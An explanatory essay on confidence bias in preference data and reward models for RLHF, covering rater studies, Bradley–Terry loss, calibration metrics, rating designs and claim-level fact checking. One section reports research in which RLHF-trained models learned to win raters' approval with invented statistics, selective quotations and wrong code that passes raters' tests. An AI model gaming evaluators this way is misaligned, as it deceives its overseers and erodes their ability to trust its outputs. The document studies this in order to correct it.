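# Correcting confidence bias in preference data and reward training

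## How confident wording comes to be rewarded, and how calibration is measured

Confidence bias is the extra credit that a rater gives an answer for sounding sure, with correctness held fixed. The raters are people who compare answers from language models, and the records of which answers they judged better make up preference data. Developers use this data to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score and can pick up the raters' bias along with their better judgements. They then train a language model, called the policy, to score well, and it may end up sounding sure of things it gets wrong.

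The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) still calls it the dominant way of aligning large language models with what users want. Researchers have proposed corrections for confidence bias at every stage. Comparing them requires some understanding of how confident wording comes to be rewarded, and a way to measure whether a model's confidence is justified.

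### From a rating to a policy

One answer to the question "What is the capital of Tanzania?" might be "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam," and another might be "I'm not certain, but I think it's Dodoma." The second answer is right. A model could plausibly make the mistake in the first, which *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses as its example of a confident wrong answer.

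Raters who know Tanzania's capital, or look it up, will choose Dodoma, but the others can judge only by the wording and may well take an unhedged answer as a sign of knowledge. Preference data normally record the choice but not the reason for it, so if 60 of 100 raters choose Dar es Salaam, any votes for tone will look the same as votes for a correct fact.

Next comes the reward model. The standard assumption, which *RewardUQ* (2026) also adopts, is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning. For a question $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$,

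$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the pairwise preference loss over all recorded pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

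where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. In words, the reward model pays a small penalty when it scores the winner well above the loser and a large one when it has them the wrong way round. A winner 2 points ahead costs 0.13; a winner 2 points behind costs 2.13. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula.

With 60 votes against 40, the average loss on the Tanzania pair is lowest when $\sigma$ of the gap equals 0.6, which puts Dar es Salaam ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. A reward model that learns this gap has fit its data perfectly, and more votes from similar raters would only confirm it. Confidence bias therefore differs from the problem that *RewardUQ* addresses, which is a reward model's uncertainty after training on a limited sample of preferences.

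A reward model also has to score answers to questions that no rater saw, so it relies on features that recur across pairs. "I'm not certain" can appear in an answer on any topic, while the fact about Dodoma helps with only one question. If hedged answers lose somewhat more often than others, for whatever reason, scoring them slightly lower reduces the reward model's training loss. The hedge may not be what influenced the raters, since a model can learn a feature that merely correlates with their choices, as Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?*.

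Policy training then raises the expected reward, minus a penalty for straying too far from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference distribution, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the result. At an illustrative $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58. If the reference model answered "I'm not certain, but I think it's Dodoma" ten times as often as it stated Dar es Salaam, the optimal policy would state Dar es Salaam nearly six times as often as it gave the hedged answer.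 Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but the example illustrates how a modest majority among raters can produce a much stronger tendency in the policy.

Confident wording does no harm when the model is right. "The capital is Dodoma" would earn the same reward for tone and be a better answer than the hedged one. But dropping the hedge raises the reward whether or not the model is right, so the reader loses the one cue that distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

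### What raters miss in assertive answers

The most direct test of how much raters rely on tone is in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Five models of the time wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Before each request, the model received one of four instructions that raters never saw, or no instruction as a baseline. One instruction told the model to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. The other two varied the complexity of the language.

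Three groups of crowdworkers then judged the 1,500 resulting texts. The first group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The second marked whether each of several kinds of error was present. The third rated assertiveness and complexity. Nobody could work in more than one group, so a rater's judgment of a text's tone could not directly affect a score for its quality.

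An instruction to sound unsure might change how many errors a model makes, as well as how many a reader notices. To allow for this, the researchers checked a subset of 300 examples for each error type themselves and used their judgements to estimate the true error rates. They left out refusals because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5 percent to 24 percent, though they report that including refusals barely changes the conclusions. In the table below, an inconsistency is a place where the response misrepresents something in the request.

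| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistencies: crowdworkers | Inconsistencies: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers missed errors in all three sets of answers, but they missed far more in assertive text. Under the authoritative instruction, the authors found factual errors about eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did, compared with less than twice as often under the cautious one. The two groups' error counts also ranked the sets in opposite orders, with the authoritative answers most accurate by the crowdworkers' count and least accurate by the authors'. A developer who trained on the crowdworkers' judgments would therefore have rewarded the less accurate answers.

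The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, at a median rate of over £13 an hour across the experiments, which suggests they spent under three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two texts. This may explain why they relied on tone instead of checking. The complexity of the language, by contrast, hardly affected their estimate of factual errors.

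Across the texts, overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68, where 1 is a perfect linear relation) and with complexity (0.53). An earlier experiment in the same paper helps explain why missed errors have so little effect on the overall score. Even when crowdworkers flagged a factual error, it lowered the score much less than a refusal did.

The evidence has limits. The authors served as their own experts, knowing what they expected to find, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The 300 examples were spread over five conditions, about sixty each, so the true error rate for any one condition is based on a small number of errors. Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction tended to produce shorter texts with fewer claims that could be wrong, which is how the authors explain the low error rate in that condition.

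The correlation leaves the causal direction open, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge. Raters may give answers credit for an assertive tone, or they may perceive good answers as assertive. The second possibility is harder to dismiss because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and persuasiveness is close to quality. The comparison of error rates is the stronger result because the experimenters controlled the tone of the responses.

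The paper offers only a hint that RLHF passes the bias on to a policy. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Command 52B, a Cohere model fine-tuned on preference scores but without RLHF, sounded the least assertive. The two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question, and the paper describes it as preliminary.

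### Hedges in the preference data

A year later, Zhou and colleagues traced the origin of confident wording backwards, from finished models to the reward model and then to the data. They sorted wording into "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain it's", and "weakeners", or hedges. In the GPT-3 family, the original model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version with RLHF produced more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models. This suggests that the shift comes from the preference stage, though the Llama 2 comparison cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the fine-tuning that came with it.

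They then tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project with questions about capital cities, varying only the phrase that introduces the answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers with strengtheners 0.82, and answers with hedges −1.86. People in the same study treated plain statements as confident, relying on plain and strengthened answers alike nearly 90 percent of the time and on hedged ones about 10 percent of the time.

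Finally, the researchers examined four public preference datasets used to train that reward model. Contrary to their expectation, strengtheners appeared slightly less often in chosen texts (2.72 percent) than in rejected ones (2.95 percent). Hedges appeared in 4.47 percent of chosen texts and 5.02 percent of rejected ones, and in direct comparisons raters preferred hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones. The paper therefore attributes overconfidence to raters' dislike of expressed uncertainty rather than a liking for emphasis. The quality scores that Hosking and colleagues collected follow a similar pattern, since the authoritative instruction raised them only slightly while the cautious one produced the worst-rated texts. This means a correction needs to remove the penalty on hedges, because discouraging phrases like "I'm 100% certain" would leave most of the problem in place.

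This analysis did not control for correctness, and hedged answers may be worse. In the paper's tests of chat models, 32 percent of hedged answers were right, against 53 percent of those with a strengthener. A rater who checked every fact would also reject hedged answers more often, so the dataset counts alone cannot establish confidence bias as defined above.

The reward model's preference for plain wording is also much stronger than any in the datasets. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its gap of 5.9 points between plain and hedged wording implies that raters would pick the plain version more than 99 times in 100. Reward training may have magnified a weak signal, or the short answers about capitals may have been so unlike the training texts that the scores mean little in absolute terms. The published figures do not show which explanation is right.

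Newer work on preference data supports the finding in part. Movva and colleagues used an algorithm to discover how paired responses differ, without specifying the features in advance, and then estimated how each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that Zhou and colleagues also examined, responses that express uncertainty or deflect instead of answering directly win 14 percentage points less often. In a dataset of Reddit advice, definitive, unqualified answers win 8 points more often. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applied the same kind of method to six datasets and also lists a dislike of uncertainty among the preferences it found.

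The pattern does not hold in every dataset. In Community Alignment, a dataset that samples a wide range of values, answers that depend on the reader's circumstances did no worse than definitive recommendations. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about values, answers that asserted definitive opinions did 8 points worse than neutral ones. These estimates are also correlations. Movva and colleagues filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, so their results apply more to advice and opinion than to factual questions. The HH-RLHF feature does not separate honest uncertainty from dodging the question, which raters have good reason to mark down.

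Reward models still favor confident wording. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that all five reward models they tested score a direct wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge. Earlier work by Leng and colleagues found a similar preference for answers with high confidence scores attached.

### Measuring whether confidence is earned

Researchers test whether a correction works by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Agreement between the two is called calibration. For example, if a model's stated confidence is 90 percent on each of 100 questions and it gets 60 right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

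Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|,$$

where group $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ answers. The model above has a single group, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.60, so its ECE is 0.30. Zero would be perfect. The value depends somewhat on where the group boundaries fall, because overconfident and underconfident answers that land in the same group cancel out.

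A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly can reduce its expected calibration error (ECE) to zero by saying "60 percent" every time, but its confidence then doesn't show which answers are correct. AUROC, which some papers call AUC, measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A model that always states the same confidence gets 0.5 because every pair is a tie, and 0.5 is the value for confidence that carries no information about which answers are correct.

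The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A lower score is better. When 60 of 100 answers are correct, saying 90 percent every time gives a squared difference of 0.01 for each correct answer and 0.81 for each incorrect one, for a score of 0.33. Saying 60 percent every time lowers the score to 0.24.

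Two more hypothetical models help show how the measures can give different results. Both have the same 60 correct answers, but they can distinguish 50 questions on which they do well (45 right) from 50 on which they do badly (15 right).

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on everything | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 60% on everything | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% on the stronger half, 30% on the weaker half | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
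| 99% on the stronger half, 90% on the weaker half | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

ECE does not distinguish the model that assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer from the one that assigns 90 and 30, although only the second helps a reader decide which answers to rely on. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it is the same for the model that assigns 90 and 30 and the model that assigns 99 and 90, although the latter assigns near-certainty to answers that are mostly wrong. The Brier score reflects both faults but does not separate them. It is 0.33 both for a model whose confidence is unrelated to which answers are better and for one whose confidence tracks this well but is far too high.

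A correction for confidence bias therefore has to be judged on ECE and AUROC together, because the easiest way for a policy to stop being overconfident is to hedge everything by the same amount. In the Tanzania case, a policy corrected this way could say "I think it's Dar es Salaam" as readily as "I think it's Dodoma" and still have an excellent ECE, but a reader would not know which of the two to look up. Accuracy should be reported as well, since both measures take the model's answers as given and a policy can improve its scores by changing what it answers.

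## Rating tone and correctness separately

Preference data combine raters' judgments of correctness and tone. A developer can try to separate the two during rating, or estimate the effect of tone afterwards and subtract it. Four designs do this in different ways.

| Design | What the rater sees | What the developer records | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | The answer as written | Correctness and style scores from the same person | A weighted sum, with little or no weight on style |
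| Separate raters | The answer as written | Correctness from one group, tone from another | The correctness score |
| Neutral rewriting | The same claims in one standard tone | Correctness of the claims | The correctness score, attached to the original answer |
| Later adjustment | Both answers as written | An overall preference, and a tone score for each answer | The preference minus the estimated effect of tone |

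### Several scores from one rater

For NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had raters give each response separate scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They wanted to stop reward models from learning accidental features of preference data, such as a bias toward long answers. The raters were about 200 people in the United States who first took an English assessment and a training course ending in a test on 35 sample responses. At least two people then reviewed every annotation.

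*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five scores and had at least three raters, from a pool of about 1,000, score each response. The guidelines give a response 4 for correctness if it is complete and contains nothing false or misleading, 2 if it mixes correct and incorrect information, and 0 if it is wrong throughout. Raters also tick boxes for particular faults and rate their confidence in their own correctness score. They choose the lowest confidence rating when they could not verify a key fact, so a developer could discount scores that may rest on tone.

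None of the five scores covers how sure an answer sounds. The guidelines rank a response that declines to answer for lack of internet access above one that makes up facts. But they don't specify whether "I'm not certain, but I think it's Dodoma" should get a 4 for correctness or lose a point for the hedge, so each rater has to decide.

Agreement on correctness was low at first, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.472, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.715 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three scores in closest agreement for each response. Dropping the responses on which raters still differed widely raised it to 0.793. The filtering removed about half of all the annotations.

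Higher agreement doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Suppose five people score the sentence "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam." Three trust the tone and give it a 4, and two look it up and give it a 0. The filter would keep the three 4s because they agree most closely, and discard the scores from the only two people who checked. Removing raters who often disagree with others carries the same risk when most raters don't check.

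Correctness and helpfulness scores were also closely correlated, at 0.853 in the first dataset and 0.943 in the second. In the second dataset, one score could account for 89 percent of the variation in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more to helpfulness now that nearly all responses are coherent. The correlation may also reflect the fact that the same people gave both scores, since their overall impression of a response could have shaped both.

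Hosking and colleagues found that impressions do spread in this way. As an attention check in their study of error ratings, they showed raters some responses that the model had written for a different prompt. The instructions told raters to judge each criterion separately and to pass a correct but irrelevant response on factuality. A correct recipe for sloe gin, for example, should pass on factuality even if the prompt asked for a news summary.

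Raters correctly marked these distractors down for relevance, and their ratings for repetition and refusal did not change. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an opinion of the whole response and expect a bad one to contain errors. Asking a separate question therefore isn't enough to get a separate judgment. The test varied relevance and not tone, so it doesn't show how much confident wording would affect correctness ratings. The researchers expect precise instructions, more examples and trained raters to reduce the problem, and the HelpSteer projects provided all of these.

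Even a good correctness score has to reach the training label. The HelpSteer2 reward model produces five numbers for each response, and training minimizes the squared difference between these and the raters' scores. To train a policy, the team combined three of the numbers:

$$\text{reward} = 0.65\,\text{helpfulness} + 0.8\,\text{correctness} + 0.45\,\text{coherence}.$$

Complexity and verbosity have zero weight in the reward here, though the team gave verbosity a weight of −0.4 in one benchmark evaluation. A developer could treat assertiveness the same way, training the reward model to score confident wording and then leaving that score out of the reward.

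Setting the weight on assertiveness to zero would not repair a correctness score that tone has already affected. If raters who don't check the capital give the Dar es Salaam answer 4 each for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, its reward is 7.6. If they give the hedged Dodoma answer 3, 3 and 4, its reward is 6.15. Raters who looked up the capital would give the Dar es Salaam answer 0 for helpfulness and correctness, and its reward would fall to 1.8.

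The policies trained in the HelpSteer2 project had mixed results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model favors true answers over false ones. Reinforcement learning on the weighted sum lowered the score from 0.603 to 0.563. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because their prompts included few multiple-choice questions. Direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, raised the score to 0.632. In each pair, the team labeled the response with the higher helpfulness score as the preferred one, without using the separate correctness score.

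To test directly whether attribute ratings correct confidence bias, researchers could train one policy on single overall ratings and another on separate attribute scores for the same answers, then compare the policies' calibration. The HelpSteer2 evaluation measured helpfulness, truthfulness and response length, but not calibration.

### Different people for each question

A developer can stop a rater from fitting one score to another by giving the questions to different people. Results from Hosking and colleagues suggest that this makes a difference. They collected overall quality scores from people who had just gone through the error checklist and from people who had never seen it, and the first group's scores tracked the errors more closely. Here the checklist's influence was useful because it made overall scores more sensitive to mistakes, so a developer who separates the groups loses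 this benefit.

Raters who judge correctness can also still see the tone, even when a separate group rates it. The error checkers in the main Hosking experiment never rated assertiveness, yet they missed more errors in authoritative text. Separating the groups therefore didn't remove the bias, and the experiment doesn't show whether it reduced the bias, because no group rated both.

Developers can still use the tone scores to check the correctness scores. This requires a few hundred answers that the developer already knows to be right or wrong. If the wrong answers that sound sure get higher correctness scores than the wrong answers that sound unsure, the correctness raters have a confidence bias.

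Choosing raters who know the subject may help more than having them rate tone and correctness separately, because someone who knows Tanzania's capital doesn't need to rely on tone to judge an answer about it. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering experience for code. They encouraged raters to search the web and barred them from using language models. Agreement reached 0.890, again after the team kept only the three closest judgments for each pair. But this dataset went back to a single overall preference, on a scale from "much better" to "much worse," with a reason of one or two sentences. The reason may show that a rater relied on tone, but the preference itself again mixes tone with everything else.

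### Rewriting answers in one tone

This design hides confident wording from raters so that it can't affect their scores. A person or a language model restates every answer in the same tone, raters judge the restatement, and the developer attaches their score to the original. "It's definitely Dar es Salaam" and "It might be Dar es Salaam" would become the same sentence and receive the same mark for correctness.

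Readers rely on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones, so they don't treat a plain tone as neutral. Rewriting every answer in that tone, the obvious standard, would therefore treat all answers alike but wouldn't make raters more careful. Crowdworkers in the Hosking experiment missed most factual errors even when the models had no instruction about tone.

Hedges are harder to handle because they are part of what an answer claims. "This rash may be an allergic reaction" can be good advice even if the rash turns out to be something else. If a rewriter changes it to "This rash is an allergic reaction," it becomes a diagnosis that could be false, and the rater would penalize the model for the rewriter's error.

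The hedge in "I'm not certain, but I think it's Dodoma" is different because it describes the model's own confidence. Removing it leaves the claim about Tanzania intact but discards the claim about confidence, which may be justified. If the model gets only half of such questions right, the hedge is accurate, and removing it overstates how reliable the model is. A label based on the answer without the hedge also would not reward the policy for hedging.

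A workable version would leave hedges about the world in the text that raters see and record the model's statements about its own confidence separately. For the Tanzania answer, raters would judge "Dodoma," and the developer would have "correct" as the rating and "not certain" as the model's stated confidence. A measure of calibration compares the two. Someone would also have to check that the rewriter had not added, dropped or corrected any facts.

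In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) show that a model can change the tone of a text on demand. They had GPT-4o write a less assertive and a more assertive version of existing explanations, and survey respondents perceived the difference as intended. Respondents rated how assertive each explanation was, but not whether it was correct. Neither this team nor Hosking and colleagues had raters check facts in neutral rewrites, which would directly test this design.

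### Subtracting the effect of tone

The remaining design leaves the rating task alone and adds a tone term to the Bradley–Terry model. Let $q$ be the quality of an answer and $t$ its tone, from 0 for heavily hedged to 1 for certain. Then

$$\operatorname{logit} P(A \text{ beats } B) = (q_A - q_B) + g\,(t_A - t_B),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $g$ is the advantage that raters give to certainty.

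Suppose that when two answers are equally good, the one that sounds certain beats the hedged one 77 times in 100. Then $g = \log(0.77/0.23)$, or about 1.2. In the Tanzania example, Dar es Salaam won 60 votes to 40, a logit of 0.41. The tone difference is 1, so subtracting 1.2 leaves a quality difference of −0.8, and the model predicts that Dar es Salaam would win only 31 votes in 100 if both answers had the same tone. The developer can replace the training label of 0.60 with 0.31, or train on the original votes with the tone term included and drop that term when scoring new answers.

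Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between answers from two models, has used this method to adjust its rankings for formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a regression with terms for length, headers, bold text and lists. Each term is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, and none of the others was above 0.031. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

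In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added emoji counts and emotional tone, using a language model to sort responses into five classes from very negative to very positive. In Arena's data, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Adjusting for emotional tone is close to adjusting for confidence, but a cheerful tone is different from an assertive one, and the neutral class covers calm, factual writing that can sound entirely sure of itself. Neither analysis includes a term for how certain an answer sounds.

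The method is also harder to apply to a reward model than to a leaderboard. A leaderboard has one quality number for each language model, so the regression can compare how the same model does with long and short answers. In a reward model, $q$ comes from a network that reads each answer, and the network can learn to penalize hedges. Many ways of splitting the tone effect between $q$ and $g$ would then fit the votes equally well. To choose one, a developer needs pairs that differ only in tone, or some way to keep the network from using tone.

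A more serious failure occurs when confident answers are more often correct. In the chat models that Zhou and colleagues tested, 53 percent of confident answers were correct, compared with 32 percent of hedged ones. Suppose raters have no confidence bias, know every answer, always choose a right answer over a wrong one, and otherwise choose at random. If each pair sets a confident answer against an unrelated hedged one, only the confident answer is right in 36 percent of pairs, and only the hedged answer in 15 percent. Raters choose at random in the other 49 percent, so the confident answer wins about 60 percent of the time overall.

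A regression with no information about correctness would then estimate $g$ at about 0.43, even though these raters ignored tone. Subtracting that value would give the average emphatic answer the same score as the average hedged one, although their accuracy differs by 21 percentage points. The adjustment would remove useful signal without removing any bias. This error would be undetectable from the votes alone, because a 60–40 majority could equally come from raters who don't know the answer and trust the tone, as in the Tanzania example.

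One remedy is to add a term for correctness, so that the estimate of $g$ depends on pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong. The imaginary raters choose at random on those pairs, so $g$ is zero, as it should be. But the correctness data must come from verified facts. If they come from crowdworkers who overlook errors in assertive text, the correctness term will absorb part of the confidence bias, and the estimate of $g$ will be too low.

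LMSYS acknowledges the same difficulty with length, since an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better. It proposes randomized trials to resolve this. For tone, a trial could show different raters the same claim in randomly assigned wording and estimate $g$ from their choices. Even with a perfect estimate, the correction would only remove the effect of tone on the reward. A policy would no longer gain from sounding sure of a wrong answer, but it would have no incentive to sound confident only when it is likely to be right.

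### Scoring how sure an answer sounds

The adjustment requires a tone score for every answer, and preference datasets are too large for people to score by hand. Ghafouri and colleagues trained models to score assertiveness. They had 14 people rate 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and scientific writing. Individual raters' scores correlated with the average at around 0.7, so people agree only moderately on how assertive a text is.

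A version of GPT-4o trained on these ratings came closest to human scores. Its squared error was less than half that of earlier methods, one of which used a list of words that express certainty or doubt. In a March 2025 follow-up, an open model, Llama 3.2 11B, did better than GPT-4o on types of text absent from its training data.

The researchers then compared three quantities for GPT-4's explanations of whether political statements were true: the assertiveness predicted by their scoring model, the assertiveness perceived by 467 Americans (1,868 ratings in all), and what they call internal certainty. Internal certainty here means the confidence score GPT-4 outputs when prompted for one, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of statements. Predicted and perceived assertiveness correlated at 0.59. Internal certainty correlated at only 0.15 with perceived assertiveness and 0.05 with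 predicted assertiveness.

These last two figures probably exaggerate the mismatch, because two of the three versions of each explanation were the rewrites described above, which changed the tone but not the model's certainty about the statement. In a separate comparison without the rewrites, the correlation between certainty and predicted assertiveness was 0.3. That is still weak, and a reader who judged GPT-4's certainty from its wording would often be wrong.

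A more worrying result for correcting confidence bias is that much of the scoring model's agreement with people came from telling the three versions apart. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.37 among the more assertive versions and 0.05 among the less assertive ones. Raters and reward models penalize hedged answers, so an adjustment has to measure the tone of those answers well. Random errors in the tone scores would also push the estimate of $g$ towards zero and leave part of the penalty in place. Before using such a model, a developer should compare its scores with human ratings on hedged answers alone, since this weakness doesn't show in the overall correlation.

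## Checking claims before they are rated

Separating tone from correctness helps only if raters can tell which answers are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF makes this harder.

### What unaided raters miss

Raters worked on one of two tasks. In the reading task, they had three minutes to choose the right one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. They could see which answer a model had chosen and its argument for it. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program solved a given problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. The reading task paid $3 for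 a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, while the programming task paid up to $9 for a correct verdict and as little as $1 for a wrong one.

Raters judged each model's answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which version had produced them. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on judgments of the same kind of argument, made with no time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated one by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Their raters typically checked programs similarly, with two or three simple tests.

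| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the models had mainly become better at winning approval. Random guessing on the reading task would be wrong half the time, and raters did worse than that on answers from the first trained model. They weren't trying less hard, since readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

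Much of the change was in the content of the answers. Before RLHF, the reading model's answers sometimes supported both options or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, each answer consistently supported one option with invented statistics or selected quotations that raters found convincing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs could pass every test a rater tried. Neither rewriting these answers in a neutral tone nor subtracting a score for assertiveness would remove the invented statistics. Wen and colleagues didn't measure how sure the answers sounded, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from confident wording.

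Giving raters more time may not solve the problem either. The reward model trained on untimed judgments led to the larger increase in errors on the reading task, but the two reward models also differed in other ways.

Wen and colleagues got better results in a further experiment, where they rewarded the models only for correct answers and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than before. On the reading task, the explanations became unconvincing, so raters often chose "not sure." On programs, raters' confidence became better calibrated. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks had known answers. In most preference data, nobody knows the answers in advance, so a developer has to establish them claim by claim.

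### From an answer to a checked label

Suppose two models are asked for the capital of Tanzania. One answers, "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam. It is the country's largest city and lies on the Indian Ocean." The other answers, "I'm not certain, but I think it's Dodoma, which lies inland."

A checker first splits each answer into claims and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone. For example, "It lies on the Indian Ocean" becomes "Dar es Salaam lies on the Indian Ocean." The checker then searches the web for each claim and collects passages from the results. A language model compares the claim with those passages and gives a verdict. In *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the verdict is supported, contradicted or undecided.

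| Answer | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First | The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam | Contradicted |
| First | Dar es Salaam is Tanzania's largest city | Supported |
| First | Dar es Salaam lies on the Indian Ocean | Supported |
| Second | The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma | Supported |
| Second | Dodoma lies inland | Supported |

The last step turns the verdicts into a preference. If the developer compares the share of supported claims, the second answer wins, because both of its claims are supported and only two of the first answer's three are. The hedge doesn't lower the second answer's share, because "I'm not certain" is not a claim about Tanzania and the checker leaves it out when splitting the answer into claims.

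Comparing the share of supported claims favors short answers, since "Dodoma" alone would also score 100 percent. Comparing the number of supported claims would give a tie here, and would reward a policy for padding its answers with easy facts. VERIFACT therefore also measures recall, the share of a reference list of relevant facts that the answer covers. Counting undecided claims as false penalizes true statements about obscure subjects, but ignoring them encourages the policy to make claims nobody can check.

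A developer can also give a language model the verdicts and the original answers and ask which answer is better. The model can then take into account that the user asked about the capital, not the coast. But its input also includes the original wording, so tone can still affect the label.

### Language models as annotators

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built an annotator of this last kind. A language model selects tools that suit a pair of answers, checks each claim on the web or runs code, and then uses the results to choose the better answer. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary language model judge chooses instead.

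To test the web check, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write two factual answers, most about five sentences long, to each of 100 prompts. They planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair and tried to leave its style unchanged. An annotator was right if it preferred the unaltered answer.

With a simple instruction to pick the better text, GPT-4o was right 63 percent of the time without the tools and 81 percent with them. With a more elaborate prompt from the ArenaHard benchmark, which asks the model to write its own answer for comparison, it was right 78 percent of the time without the tools and 80 percent with them. The tools helped every judge in the test, but the better prompt alone improved GPT-4o's accuracy by 15 points, compared with 18 points for adding the tools to the simple prompt. Developers should therefore try a better prompt before paying for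 a search on every claim.

Three human annotators judged the same pairs. They called 18 percent of the pairs ties and were right on 77 percent of the rest, or about 72 percent overall if each tie counts as half right. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue may explain why their best AI annotators did better than the humans.

The two answers in each pair have a similar style, so this experiment tests whether an annotator can find errors but not whether it can resist confident wording. A test of confidence bias would make the false answer sound more confident than the true one.

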